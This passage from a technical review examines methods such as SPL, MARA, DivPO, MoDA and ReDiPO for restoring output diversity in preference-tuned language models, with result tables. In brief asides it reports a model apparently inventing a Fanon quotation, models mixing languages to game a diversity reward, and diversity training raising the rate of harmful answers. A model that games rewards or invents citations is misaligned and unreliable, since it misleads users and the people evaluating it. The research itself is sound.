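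In another test, the models responded to 60 political statements, 32 times each. On the typical statement, SPL at a global temperature of 2 varied its level of agreement about as much as DPO at a temperature of 1.4, and its answers were more coherent. But coherent answers can still be wrong. One of the SPL answers printed in the paper supports its point with a Frantz Fanon quotation, with a page number, that appears to be invented.

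The maths tests used a stronger training recipe and 200 problems from each of two collections. The model made up to 128 attempts at a problem, which counted as solved if any attempt was right. These are the results on GSM8K, the school maths set:

| Difficulty and attempts | DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | SPL, global temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 1 attempt | 34.2% | 26.4% | 24.3% |
| Easy, 128 attempts | 98.8% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
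| Medium, 1 attempt | 9.0% | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| Medium, 128 attempts | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% |
| Hard, 1 attempt | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Hard, 128 attempts | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% |

SPL did best on hard problems with many attempts, and needed 84 attempts to match DPO's results with 128. Repetition partly explains this. At 128 attempts, 30% to 40% of the solutions were repeats, and SPL produced 17% more distinct solutions than DPO on GSM8K.

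On easy problems, SPL lowered the chance of a right first answer from 34% to 24%, which is worse for someone who asks only once. Over 128 attempts, that drop makes no visible difference to the chance of getting at least one right answer, while raising the success rate per attempt from 1% to 2% lifts that chance from 72% to 92%. This trade-off suits a system with a program that can pick out the right answer, but a person asking a factual question usually has no such program.

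SPL's gain on hard problems also depended on the setting. At a global temperature of 1.2, SPL solved 43.1% of the hard GSM8K problems in 128 attempts, less than plain DPO but much more than the 21.7% solved with ordinary temperature. On the harder MATH collection, 1.2 was the better setting, and SPL solved 31.9% against DPO's 28.0%. When both methods used min-p sampling, DPO did better on hard GSM8K problems and SPL did better on hard MATH problems. Min-p sampling, which needs no training, can thus recover a good part of the benefit.

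The third test measured calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and MMLU, DPO made calibration worse than it was after supervised fine-tuning, while SPL at higher global temperatures made it better, with similar accuracy. At global temperatures slightly above 1, SPL was also a little more accurate than DPO.

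This is useful for detecting errors, but it isn't evidence that SPL beats ordinary temperature. The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, and for a single token the two kinds of temperature are the same operation. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary temperature works well in such cases. Good calibration also doesn't make a model's answers consistent. A model that gives Canberra a probability of 70% will name another city in about three in ten samples, unless the software always picks the most probable answer.

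### One setting for two kinds of prompt

SPL uses the same $\alpha$ for every prompt, so the question is whether a single value can suppress wrong answers and keep a range of good ones. With an indifferent reference model and two possible answers, this is how often the model gives the one with the lower reward:

| Reward gap | Raters who prefer the better answer | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
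| 3 | 95% | about 1 in 10 trillion | 4.7% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 1.8% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 27% | 47.5% |

At $\alpha = 0.1$, a gap of 3 leaves almost no wrong answers, while a gap of 0.1 leaves a 73/27 split between two good ones. This is close to what we want from one model. But a gap of 0.4, where only 60% of raters prefer one story to another, removes nearly all the variety. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 would keep both stories, but the model would also give a wrong or dangerous answer 5% of the time, matching the share of ratings that favoured one. Someone who repeated a dangerous request 15 times would then have a better than even chance of getting help.

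Selectivity therefore depends on a reward model that gives equally good answers equal scores. Jiang and colleagues' comparison with human ratings suggests that reward models are least reliable when answers are equally good, and raters' preference for familiar text could skew the scores further. Splitting the penalty doesn't correct this. If the reference model gives the answers equal probability, SPL at $\alpha = 0.1$ is identical to the standard objective at $\beta = 0.1$. A single-number reward also can't distinguish taste from error in a 60/40 split, which is one reason some researchers treat rewards as distributions.

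The best value of $\alpha$ seems to differ between tasks. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, split the penalty in the same way but used it to reduce entropy. In SPL's terms, they tried global temperatures below 1. At 0.9, the entropy of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers fell from 1.32 to 1.11, and its scores rose slightly on all four of their main tests, including from 26.4% to 28.8% on GSM8K and from 59.6% to 60.9% on IFEval. The GSM8K gain is within the variation between runs, but these tests have checkable answers, and Slocum and colleagues also found that more entropy hurt the first attempt on tests of this kind. The derivation allows a different $\alpha$ for each prompt, but neither group tried it.

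### Making good answers tie

If unequal scores for good answers are the problem, one could change the scores. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this. It argues that the optimal solution to the standard objective is often collapsed by construction, so better optimisation would only bring a model closer to collapse.

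The first of their two reasons is the exponential effect of reward gaps. At $\beta = 0.001$, a value they describe as common, a gap of 0.1 makes the better answer about $10^{43}$ times more probable than one that was equally likely under the reference model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every answer keeps a probability above zero. The probabilities do stay above zero, but in practice a model will never produce an answer with odds of 1 to $10^{43}$.

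The second reason is that equally rewarded answers keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. If the reference model favoured one of two correct answers by 99 to 1, so does the ideal tuned model. SPL would help somewhat, because a global temperature of 2 turns 99 to 1 into about 10 to 1, but it also raises the relative probability of wrong answers in the same way.

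GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. It leaves rewards below a threshold $\tau$ alone. Among the answers at or above the threshold, it picks the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor, $z$, and gives every good answer $y$ the reward

$$\bar R(y) = R(z) + \beta\big(\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$$

Suppose two good answers have reference probabilities of 0.60 and 0.03, the anchor's reward is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The rarer answer then gets a reward of $1 + 0.1 \times \log 20$, or about 1.3. In the formula for the ideal model, the extra reward exactly cancels the low reference probability, so both answers are equally likely. Small differences between their original scores also disappear, because both answers now use the anchor's score.

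In their simplest test, they asked a 3-billion-parameter model to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. With the ordinary penalty, all but one run settled on a single number, usually 1, which the untrained model already favoured. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often and still learned the required format.

The results on creative questions were less clear. Here are the scores of a small Qwen model before and after training with a reward model. RLOO is another reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers, and MARA ran on top of a similar one:

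| Training | Reward from a second reward model | Distinct kinds of answer | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The counts of distinct kinds have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the forward KL version looks like a real improvement, and embedding diversity didn't improve. Ordinary training had barely reduced the number of kinds. The theory describes the result of perfect training, and these runs evidently stopped well short of that.

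MARA's threshold is attractive for handling both kinds of prompt because it uses the reward model only to decide which answers are good enough. But the threshold has to suit the prompt. For the creative questions, GX-Chen and colleagues set it at an upper percentile of the scores in each batch, so some answers always pass. If 1990 passed along with the correct date, 1989, for the fall of the Berlin Wall, the ideal model would give both equally often. The formula also treats every string of text as a separate answer. A clumsy or unusually long wording has a low reference probability, so it gets a larger bonus than a plain wording with the same meaning.

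### Whether average reward is the cause

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* puts the blame on the head start that common answers get during training. In an idealised model with no KL penalty, the paper proves that the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where $a_i$ is answer $i$'s reward minus the current average. Take two right answers with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, and a wrong one with 0.2. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the average is 0.8 and both right answers have an advantage of 0.2. The products are 0.10 and 0.06, so the more common right answer pulls ahead although the rewards are equal.

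As the wrong answer disappears, the advantages shrink towards zero and the drift slows. If all the answers had equal rewards from the start, the formula predicts no drift. The paper describes the drift as exponential and unavoidable, which is an overstatement in this case.

GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis implies that, under a KL penalty, two equally rewarded answers should settle back at their ratio in the reference model. Without a penalty, the more common answer can go beyond that ratio. These accounts can both be right, since the first describes where training with a penalty ends up and the second describes how probabilities change during training without one. Developers use both setups. The reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, for example, had no KL penalty.

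The remedy, called inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by how often that answer appears in the sampled group. In the idealised model, training then settles where probability is proportional to reward. On three reasoning tasks small enough for a program to list every valid answer, this greatly increased the share of valid answers that a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model found:

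| Task | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring causes | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Reconstructing 3D shapes | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Finding logical rules | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are much larger than MARA's on creative questions, but the setting was also far more favourable because software could tell exactly when two answers were the same. Ten sampled stories will nearly always be ten different strings, so dividing by frequency would scale them all equally and have no effect unless one first grouped the stories by meaning. The results also depended on details such as group size. With one setting for handling rare answers, a group of 16 samples gave 43.9% on the first task and a group of 32 gave 25.6%.

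Making each answer's probability proportional to its reward would also be risky on prompts where answers should agree. If a refusal gets a reward of 1 and a dangerous answer gets 0.01, the idealised model gives the dangerous answer about 1% of the time. With a small $\beta$, the exponential formula would make that answer extremely rare. The paper recommends combining diversity with constraints on factuality and harmlessness.

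### Changing the kind of penalty

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead trace collapse to reverse KL, the standard form of the KL penalty. Reverse KL averages over the tuned model's own answers, so it only slightly penalizes the model for dropping an answer that the reference model gives. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers, and it becomes very large if the tuned model stops giving even one of them. Both papers recommend objectives closer to forward KL.

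GX-Chen and colleagues disagree, arguing that reverse KL favours a single kind of answer mainly when a model is too limited to match its target, and that a flexible model can match a broad target with either forward or reverse KL. A forward KL penalty changes the formula for the ideal model, but equally rewarded answers keep the same relative probabilities as in the reference model. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing KL with another measure from the same broad family doesn't remove the bias towards majority preferences.

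The best experimental evidence for changing the penalty comes from Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write database queries, then tested it on similar questions (Bird), on questions from another collection (Spider) and on maths, which the training didn't cover. Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetrical relative of KL. Except in the first column, a problem counts as solved if any of several attempts is right:

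| Penalty | Bird, 1 attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Maths, 8 to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| None (GRPO) | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

Forward and reverse KL did about equally well on the kind of question used in training, but forward KL preserved other abilities that reverse KL lost. This doesn't contradict GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis, which treats each prompt separately and doesn't cover damage that spreads between prompts through shared weights. Li and colleagues' forward KL term in effect makes the model rehearse answers it gave before training, which is a well-known way to prevent forgetting. The scores count problems solved, so they don't show whether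 the model kept several different solutions to each one.

Where their method applies the penalty may matter as much as which divergence it uses. It penalizes changes only on questions that the model answered correctly in at least six of eight tries before training, and leaves the model free to change on the rest. When Li and colleagues applied the Jensen–Shannon penalty to every question instead, the score for one attempt on Bird fell from 62.8% to 57.4%, while the score for 16 attempts rose from 72.4% to 76.6%. Both changes are far larger than the gap between forward and reverse KL on the same questions. Choosing where to apply the penalty is a step towards treating different prompts differently, but this version sorts prompts by whether the model already answers them correctly, which can't be checked for a request such as writing a story.

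## Diverse Preference Optimization and rewards for unusual good answers

DPO learns from pairs of answers, so developers can also encourage variety by choosing different pairs, without changing the loss or the penalty. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivPO, a method that chooses pairs to favour unusual answers, provided those answers are also good.

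### Pairing a rare good answer with a common poor one

DivPO samples a pool of answers to each prompt and scores them with a reward model. It puts the answers with the highest rewards in one group and those with the lowest in another. A setting called ρ controls how wide the groups are, and Lanchantin and colleagues varied it from 1% to 50%. DivPO then takes the rarest answer in the high-reward group as the preferred answer and the most common answer in the low-reward group as the rejected one. The model trains on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.

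The researchers tried three measures of rarity: how improbable an answer is under the model, how seldom its words occur in the rest of its group, and the opinion of another language model. Here is an invented pool of six stories about a doctor and a close family member, using the first measure:

| Story | Reward | Rarity (−log probability) |
|---|---|---|
| A. Dr. Amelia nurses her ailing father | 0.90 | 40 |
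| B. Dr. Amelia saves her father's life | 0.86 | 43 |
| C. A retired surgeon teaches his granddaughter to stitch a torn kite | 0.80 | 71 |
| D. Dr. Amelia's father is ill and she feels sad | 0.45 | 38 |
| E. A dentist argues with her brother, who is also her son | 0.35 | 60 |
| F. Non-words and fragments of code | 0.10 | 95 |

With ρ at 50%, A, B and C form the high-reward group and D, E and F the low-reward group. DivPO chooses C, the rarest of the good stories, and rejects D, the most common of the poor ones. F is the rarest of all, but its reward is too low for it to be chosen. In the researchers' experiments, ordinary DPO pairs the highest-reward answer with the lowest-reward one. Here it would choose A and reject F, which teaches the model to avoid nonsense but also to write more about Dr. Amelia. With a very small ρ, each group holds a single answer and DivPO picks the same pair as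 DPO.

The same rule could favor a wrong answer to a factual question. If nine of ten sampled answers give 1989 as the year the Berlin Wall fell and one gives 1990, the wrong date is the rarest answer, and DivPO would prefer it unless its reward were low. The same could happen with a dangerous request if one answer complied and nine refused. DivPO therefore depends on the reward model to separate acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, though it doesn't need a reliable ranking of the acceptable ones.

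### Personas and keywords for stories

In the first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct invented people, giving each a first name, a city and an occupation in a fixed data format. Lanchantin and colleagues measured diversity as the number of different names, cities or occupations divided by the number of correctly formatted answers. "Online" means that the model kept producing new answers during training:

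| Training | Average diversity | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| DivPO (rarity by probability) | 45.7% | 97.3% |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | nearly 100% |
| Online DivPO (rarity by word frequency) | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The paper's headline gain of 45.6% is the difference in percentage points between the two online methods. Online DivPO was more than six times as diverse as the other method. The reward only checked the format, and both groups contained only correctly formatted answers, so each pair compared a rare answer with a common one of equal quality. This is about the easiest case for DivPO, because software can check the format and nearly any name or city is acceptable.

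The second experiment asked for five words that could appear in a story with a given title. A reward model called ArmoRM judged quality, and the researchers counted the different words in 16 lists per title. They also measured entropy and how far the combined lists shrank when compressed, since repetitive text compresses well. The last column below shows how often ArmoRM preferred a model's list to one from the untrained model:

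| Training | Different words | Mean reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | 0.118 | – |
| DPO | 31.1 | 0.176 | 83.5% |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 34.3 | 0.172 | 84.1% |
| DivPO, ρ = 20% | 44.4 | 0.165 | 75.9% |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 54.3 | 0.165 | 67.7% |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 72.1 | 0.145 | 39.7% |

The reported 74.6% increase in story diversity is the rise from 31.1 to 54.3 words, so it applies to these keyword lists and not to whole stories. With that increase, the mean reward fell by about 6% and the win rate by 16 points, although the abstract describes the win rates as similar. At ρ = 10%, where the win rate matched DPO's, diversity rose by only 10%. DivPO still gave at least as much diversity as DPO at any given level of reward, even after the researchers adjusted DPO's $\beta$.

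The untrained Llama model wrote a paragraph from each list of keywords to produce whole stories. The DivPO keywords at ρ = 30% led to 814 different words per title, 15% more than the 708 from DPO's keywords. All these measures count words, so they can't show whether the stories had different plots. A later version of the paper also reports a 46.2% gain in diversity over DPO on general instructions, with a 2.4% higher win rate. The persona and story experiments included no factual or safety tests after training.

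### Raters' preference for familiar text

DivPO's preference for rare answers could offset a bias in the ratings themselves. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favour text that is familiar and easy to process, even when it is no better. They call this typicality bias, and model it by adding a bonus to an answer's true reward:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \lambda \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

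Here the reference is a base model, whose probabilities indicate how typical a text is. A positive $\lambda$ means that raters favour typical text. Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal tuned model gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\lambda/\beta}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, the exponent on the reference probability is 2, so two equally good answers whose probabilities started at a ratio of 3 to 1 end up at 9 to 1. Without the bias, the ratio would have stayed at 3 to 1, as in GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis of equally rewarded answers.

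To test for the bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. The more typical answer in a pair tended to be rated more helpful. Being one standard deviation more typical multiplied an answer's odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 1.42 or 1.47, depending on which base model was used to measure typicality. Tuning magnifies this effect, and at $\beta = 0.1$ a factor of 1.42 becomes about 33.

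This is good evidence that more typical answers tend to get higher ratings, but it doesn't establish that raters prefer familiar text for its own sake. Of two equally correct answers, one can be clearer or better organised, and that answer may also be more probable under a base model. In four more preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one in 54% to 62% of pairs. Those pairs weren't matched on correctness, and GPT-4 rather than people annotated one of the datasets.

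Using models as raters may not avoid the problem. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes work by Wataoka and colleagues (2024), who found that model judges prefer text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. The paper's own experiments found that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes how strongly the model prefers predictable writing when judging.

DivPO can counter a mild typicality bias because it ignores small differences in reward within the top group. Even if A's lead of 0.10 over C in the pool above came entirely from its familiarity, DivPO would still prefer C. But if the bias lowered C's reward to 0.40, below D's, C would drop out of the top group and DivPO could not choose it. This is an inference from how the method works, since Lanchantin and colleagues didn't measure typicality bias.

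Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed Verbalized Sampling, a way to increase diversity without further training. Instead of asking a model for one joke about coffee, for example, a user asks for five, with the probability of each. The researchers reason that even a collapsed model's most likely response to such a request is a varied list. On poems, a tuned 70-billion-parameter Tülu model kept 24% of its base model's diversity with an ordinary prompt and 67% with Verbalized Sampling. As with removing the chat template, changing the prompt produced more variety from the same weights.

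Asking for probabilities may add little to asking for a list. When people rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, the average was 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for Verbalized Sampling, though Verbalized Sampling's lead over lists was larger on poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities when asked plainly and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. Zhang, Yu and colleagues report no loss of accuracy or safety on commonsense and safety prompts, but those tests measured the effects of changing the prompt, not of training.

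### Numbered roles and a quality threshold

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to give varied answers only on request. The method, MoDA, requests them by adding a line such as "You are role 3" to the system prompt, the developer's instructions that come before the user's message. During training, the model answers each prompt under six numbered roles and earns extra reward when an answer differs from the other five. The roles have no descriptions, so the model learns during training how they should differ. Leaving out the line is meant to restore the model's usual behavior.

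MoDA sets a separate quality threshold for each prompt. A frozen copy of the original model gives five answers, and a reward model scores them. From their lowest, average and highest scores, the threshold is

$$\tau = s_{\min} + a\,(s_{\max} - \bar{s})$$

Suppose the five scores are 2, 4, 5, 5 and 9, and the setting $a$ is 0.5. The threshold is then $2 + 0.5 \times (9-5) = 4$. An answer must score at least 4 to earn any reward for diversity, so in this example one that scores slightly below the original model's average can still qualify. A separate reward for quality levels off well above the threshold so that it doesn't overwhelm the reward for diversity.

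The diversity score depends only on the most similar of the other answers:

$$d_i = \min_{j \neq i}\frac{1-\cos(e_i,e_j)}{2}$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of answer $i$ and the cosine measures similarity. Suppose three of six metaphors describe time as a river and the other three as a thief. If we count metaphors as simply the same or different, the mean pairwise distance is 0.6, which looks healthy. But each metaphor has two near-copies, so its distance to its nearest neighbour is about zero and it earns almost nothing.

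To discourage the model from gaming this score, three penalties apply to excessive length, answers in the wrong language, and faulty formatting or mentions of the role. The language penalty was necessary because without it, some models mixed languages to make their answers look different, and quality fell.

These are the results for Qwen3-8B without written reasoning. The diversity tests used the roles, while the accuracy tests left them out:

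| Training | Distance, open-ended requests | Distance, NoveltyBench | Quality, NoveltyBench | Accuracy, seven standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.132 | 0.224 | 4.58 | 62.9% |
| DivPO | 0.274 | 0.380 | 4.87 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.482 | 0.470 | 5.47 | 73.2% |

When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the MoDA model gave 40 different shades, while the original model gave 18. Training increased diversity beyond the effect of the role prompts, since MoDA's distance scores were 77% higher than the original model's with the same prompts. A version that rewarded only diversity gave the most varied answers, but its accuracy collapsed when it used the roles. Adding weighted quality and diversity rewards without a threshold also worked less well. At high diversity weights, the model gained variety but lost accuracy when using the roles.

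The improvement in accuracy is harder to interpret because some of it may reflect better formatting. Most of the gain for Qwen3-8B came from two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag. In the same set of experiments, an untrained Llama model scored 16% on MMLU, where random guessing would get about 25%, which suggests that it had trouble presenting answers in the expected form.

MoDA may also have made some answers too varied. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, MoDA raised the distance on open-ended requests from 0.136 to 0.909. The resulting average similarity of 0.09 is about what one would expect from texts on unrelated subjects. Quality on NoveltyBench also fell from 4.90 to 3.39. The problem was milder in an example without written reasoning, which asked for a book that often appears in lists of top books. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times.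 The MoDA model named six different books, but one was a recent crime novel that seems unlikely to appear in such lists, and four of the six titles contained the letters "night".

MoDA comes closer than DivPO to combining consistent and varied behavior in one model, but somebody has to choose the mode for each prompt. *Forty Shades of Blue* tested factual questions without the roles and measured accuracy, not whether repeated answers agreed. None of its 11 test sets covered safety, and it warns that more varied output could include misleading or unsafe answers.

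### Bringing back answers from the base model

A model can't learn to prefer an idea that never appears in its pool of answers. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) therefore add answers from the base model to the pool. When they asked a tuned Qwen3-4B for a monster to put in an underground world, all ten answers were translucent spirits of lost children, with names such as Hollow Echo and Glimmerwraith.

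ReDiPO samples 16 answers from the base model and 16 from the tuned model. The tuned model then rewrites the base model's answers in its own style. The rewrites are meant to keep the original ideas. One of the researchers checked 30 rewrites per model and found that 70% to 93%, depending on the model, kept the topic at least partly. Filters then remove answers that are unsafe or follow the instructions poorly.

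ReDiPO pairs answers with similar rewards and prefers the one that is less like its nearest neighbour. In the invented pool, it could prefer the story about the surgeon and his granddaughter to the one about Dr. Amelia and her father. Because both stories are good, training on this pair would teach the model little besides variety. DivPO's pairs usually differ in both quality and rarity. ReDiPO trains on pairs of single answers but aims to make repeated samples differ.

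The table gives the number of functionally different answers in ten on NoveltyBench, and the share of HarmBench requests that got a harmful answer:

| Model | Base | Tuned | With DivPO | With ReDiPO | Harmful answers, tuned → ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 | 4.2% → 2.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.23 | 7.43 | 10.4% → 8.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 4.97 | 7.42 | 22.5% → 19.2% |

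ReDiPO recovered much of the lost variety, and choosing pairs by variety was essential to this. With random pairs from the same filtered answers, the Olmo model gave only 5.76 different answers. Leaving out the rewriting step also reduced the number, to 6.64. ReDiPO lowered some other scores. For example, Llama's score for following checkable instructions fell from 74.3% to 68.4%, although DPO and DivPO lowered it further.

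DivPO did not have the same success here, although it clearly increased variety in the *Forty Shades of Blue* experiments. The two groups used different prompts and measures, so it is hard to say why the results differ. Samuel and colleagues suspect that the tuned model's answers lacked useful alternatives, which would leave DivPO with little to choose from. Embedding distance can also reflect changes in style that don't affect the NoveltyBench count.

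The safety results are encouraging, but the falls in harmful answers are small enough to be due to chance. Unlike Larsen's tests of refusals, the scores also don't show whether someone could get a harmful answer by repeating a request. An earlier method by Chung and colleagues (2025), which gives more weight to DPO pairs whose preferred answer is unusual, shows why testing for harm matters. When trained on story prompts, it gave Qwen3-4B slightly more variety than ReDiPO did, with 6.83 different answers against 5.88. But it also raised the share of harmful answers from 4.2% to 29.6%, compared with 7.5% for ReDiPO on the same prompts. Some of that increase may have come from the earlier method's training data, which consisted of human-written stories.

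Samuel and colleagues didn't test whether answers to factual questions stayed consistent. They advise against using ReDiPO on factual tasks, where it could encourage wrong answers just because they are different.

### Different words, similar stories

Even when these methods increase measured variety, the stories may still share patterns that the measures miss. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, from a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, looked at types of opening and emotional arcs, the way a story's mood rises and falls. Both became less varied after training, even with methods designed to preserve diversity. The paper tentatively attributes this to preference data that implicitly rewards certain patterns, which training then amplifies.

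The stories Lanchantin and colleagues printed for the title "The City of Lost Sounds" show how this might happen. The stories written from DivPO keywords used 802 different words, compared with 675 for DPO. But three of the first four DivPO stories open with "In the City of Lost Sounds", and two of those continue with "the air was alive with". These examples show how a larger vocabulary can hide repetitive openings, but not that DivPO itself failed, since the untrained model wrote the paragraphs.

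The examples in *Verbalized Sampling* raise a similar question about mood. For stories beginning "Without a goodbye", the ordinary prompt produced three about a woman named Elara who vanishes from her home. The new prompt produced stories about a friend's farewell email, the death of the last star and a DJ's collapse. Their subjects differ, but all three move quickly to a sudden loss and a stunned survivor or crowd. The opening itself suggests loss, so three stories can't show whether the new prompt varies mood as well as subject. A measure based on subject would still count them as very different.

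There doesn't seem to be a published reply to the criticism. DivPO and MoDA both allow other measures of diversity, so one could reward unusual emotional arcs directly. That would protect only the patterns someone had thought to measure, and a model might still converge on others. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) tracks themes, emotions and style in stories across the stages of post-training, and a reward could use some of these measures. It criticizes earlier work for using word counts and embedding distances without specifying which qualities of a story were worth preserving.

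Another approach would let the model learn the range of patterns from its original training data. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* pretrains a model on documents paired with descriptions of their meaning, then tries to preserve the spread of those descriptions during post-training. The method resembles choosing a plan before writing and targets variety of meaning from the start. It wasn't designed to answer the workshop paper, and varied descriptions could still lead to stories with the same emotional arc.

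## Learned temperatures and randomly drawn plans

DivPO and related methods change which answers a model is trained to favor. Developers can also leave those preferences unchanged and control where randomness enters as the model writes. One way is to set the temperature separately for each prompt, low for a question about a date and high for a story. Another is to draw a short plan at random and then write the answer from it with little further randomness.

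### A network that sets the temperature

Some of the researchers behind DivPO had tried the first approach a few months earlier. *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization* (Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) added a small network to Llama 3.0 8B Instruct without changing the model's weights. The network takes the model's internal state at the end of the prompt as input and assigns a probability to each of six temperatures, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The model then writes its whole answer at the most probable temperature. A second version picks a new temperature before every token.

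Nobody has a list of correct temperatures to train on, so the training works backwards from the answers. The model answers each prompt 16 times, at temperatures drawn from the network's probabilities. A reward model scores the answers, or software checks them if the prompt is a maths problem. The temperature that produced the best answer, $\tau^c$, becomes the preferred choice, and the one that produced the worst, $\tau^r$, becomes the rejected choice. The loss is a simplified form of the DPO loss:

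$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log P(\tau^c \mid x) - \beta \log P(\tau^r \mid x)\big)$$

The rejected temperatures were necessary. High temperatures produced the most winning answers on every task, probably because they produce more very good and very bad answers. Training on the winners alone gave 78.9% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 81.6% for training on pairs.

For the main test, they trained one network on a mixture of GSM8K problems, story titles and general instructions. It chose low temperatures for maths, high ones for stories and mostly intermediate ones for general instructions. Within the general instructions, it chose 0 for a question about the capital of Guinea-Bissau and 1 for a request for a story about a bitter rivalry. This is how often its answers beat those written at a fixed temperature, with ties counted as half a win:

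| Fixed temperature | Maths | Stories | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.7% | 58.8% | 53.1% |
| 0.4 | 51.1% | 57.1% | 50.8% |
| 0.8 | 51.4% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| 1 | 51.8% | 52.1% | 54.9% |

The network did better in every comparison, but only slightly better than the best fixed temperature for each task. Unlike a fixed temperature, it doesn't have to be chosen in advance. The token-by-token version did worse, and on stories it did worse than a fixed temperature of 1. It was more useful when a single prompt had conflicting requirements. For stories in which every sentence had to begin with "Ab", its temperature averaged 0.21 on the first token of a sentence and 0.55 on the others.

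These results show that a model's internal state contains enough information to separate many factual prompts from creative ones, which SPL's single $\alpha$ can't do. But they don't show that the stories became more varied, because the reward model scored one story at a time and the researchers never compared several stories written for the same title. The highest temperature available was 1, which leaves the tuned model's probabilities unchanged. The network could therefore narrow the model's answers to maths problems, but it couldn't make the stories more varied than post-training had left them.

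### Later methods

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The End of Manual Decoding*, trained a similar add-on to set both temperature and top-p before every token. They trained it only on maths solutions, but it also worked on science questions, programming and instruction following. Its scores were within a point of those from the best fixed settings, even though the researchers had found those settings by trying them on the test questions.

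They also trained it to respond to requests about variety. A request for low diversity reduced the average temperature from 0.72 to 0.61. A request for no randomness produced only a modest reduction, too little for someone who needs the same answer every time.

In *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a model and its temperature setting together on maths. Their 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 40.9% accuracy, compared with 39.7% for the best alternative, and solved 73.5% of problems within eight tries on three of the test sets, compared with 69.2%. The model used higher temperatures in uncertain stretches of reasoning and lower ones for arithmetic and final answers, which makes sense for problems with one answer but several routes to it. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) also adjusts temperature during reinforcement learning, but it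 learns one set of probabilities over temperatures for whole batches, so it doesn't treat prompts differently.

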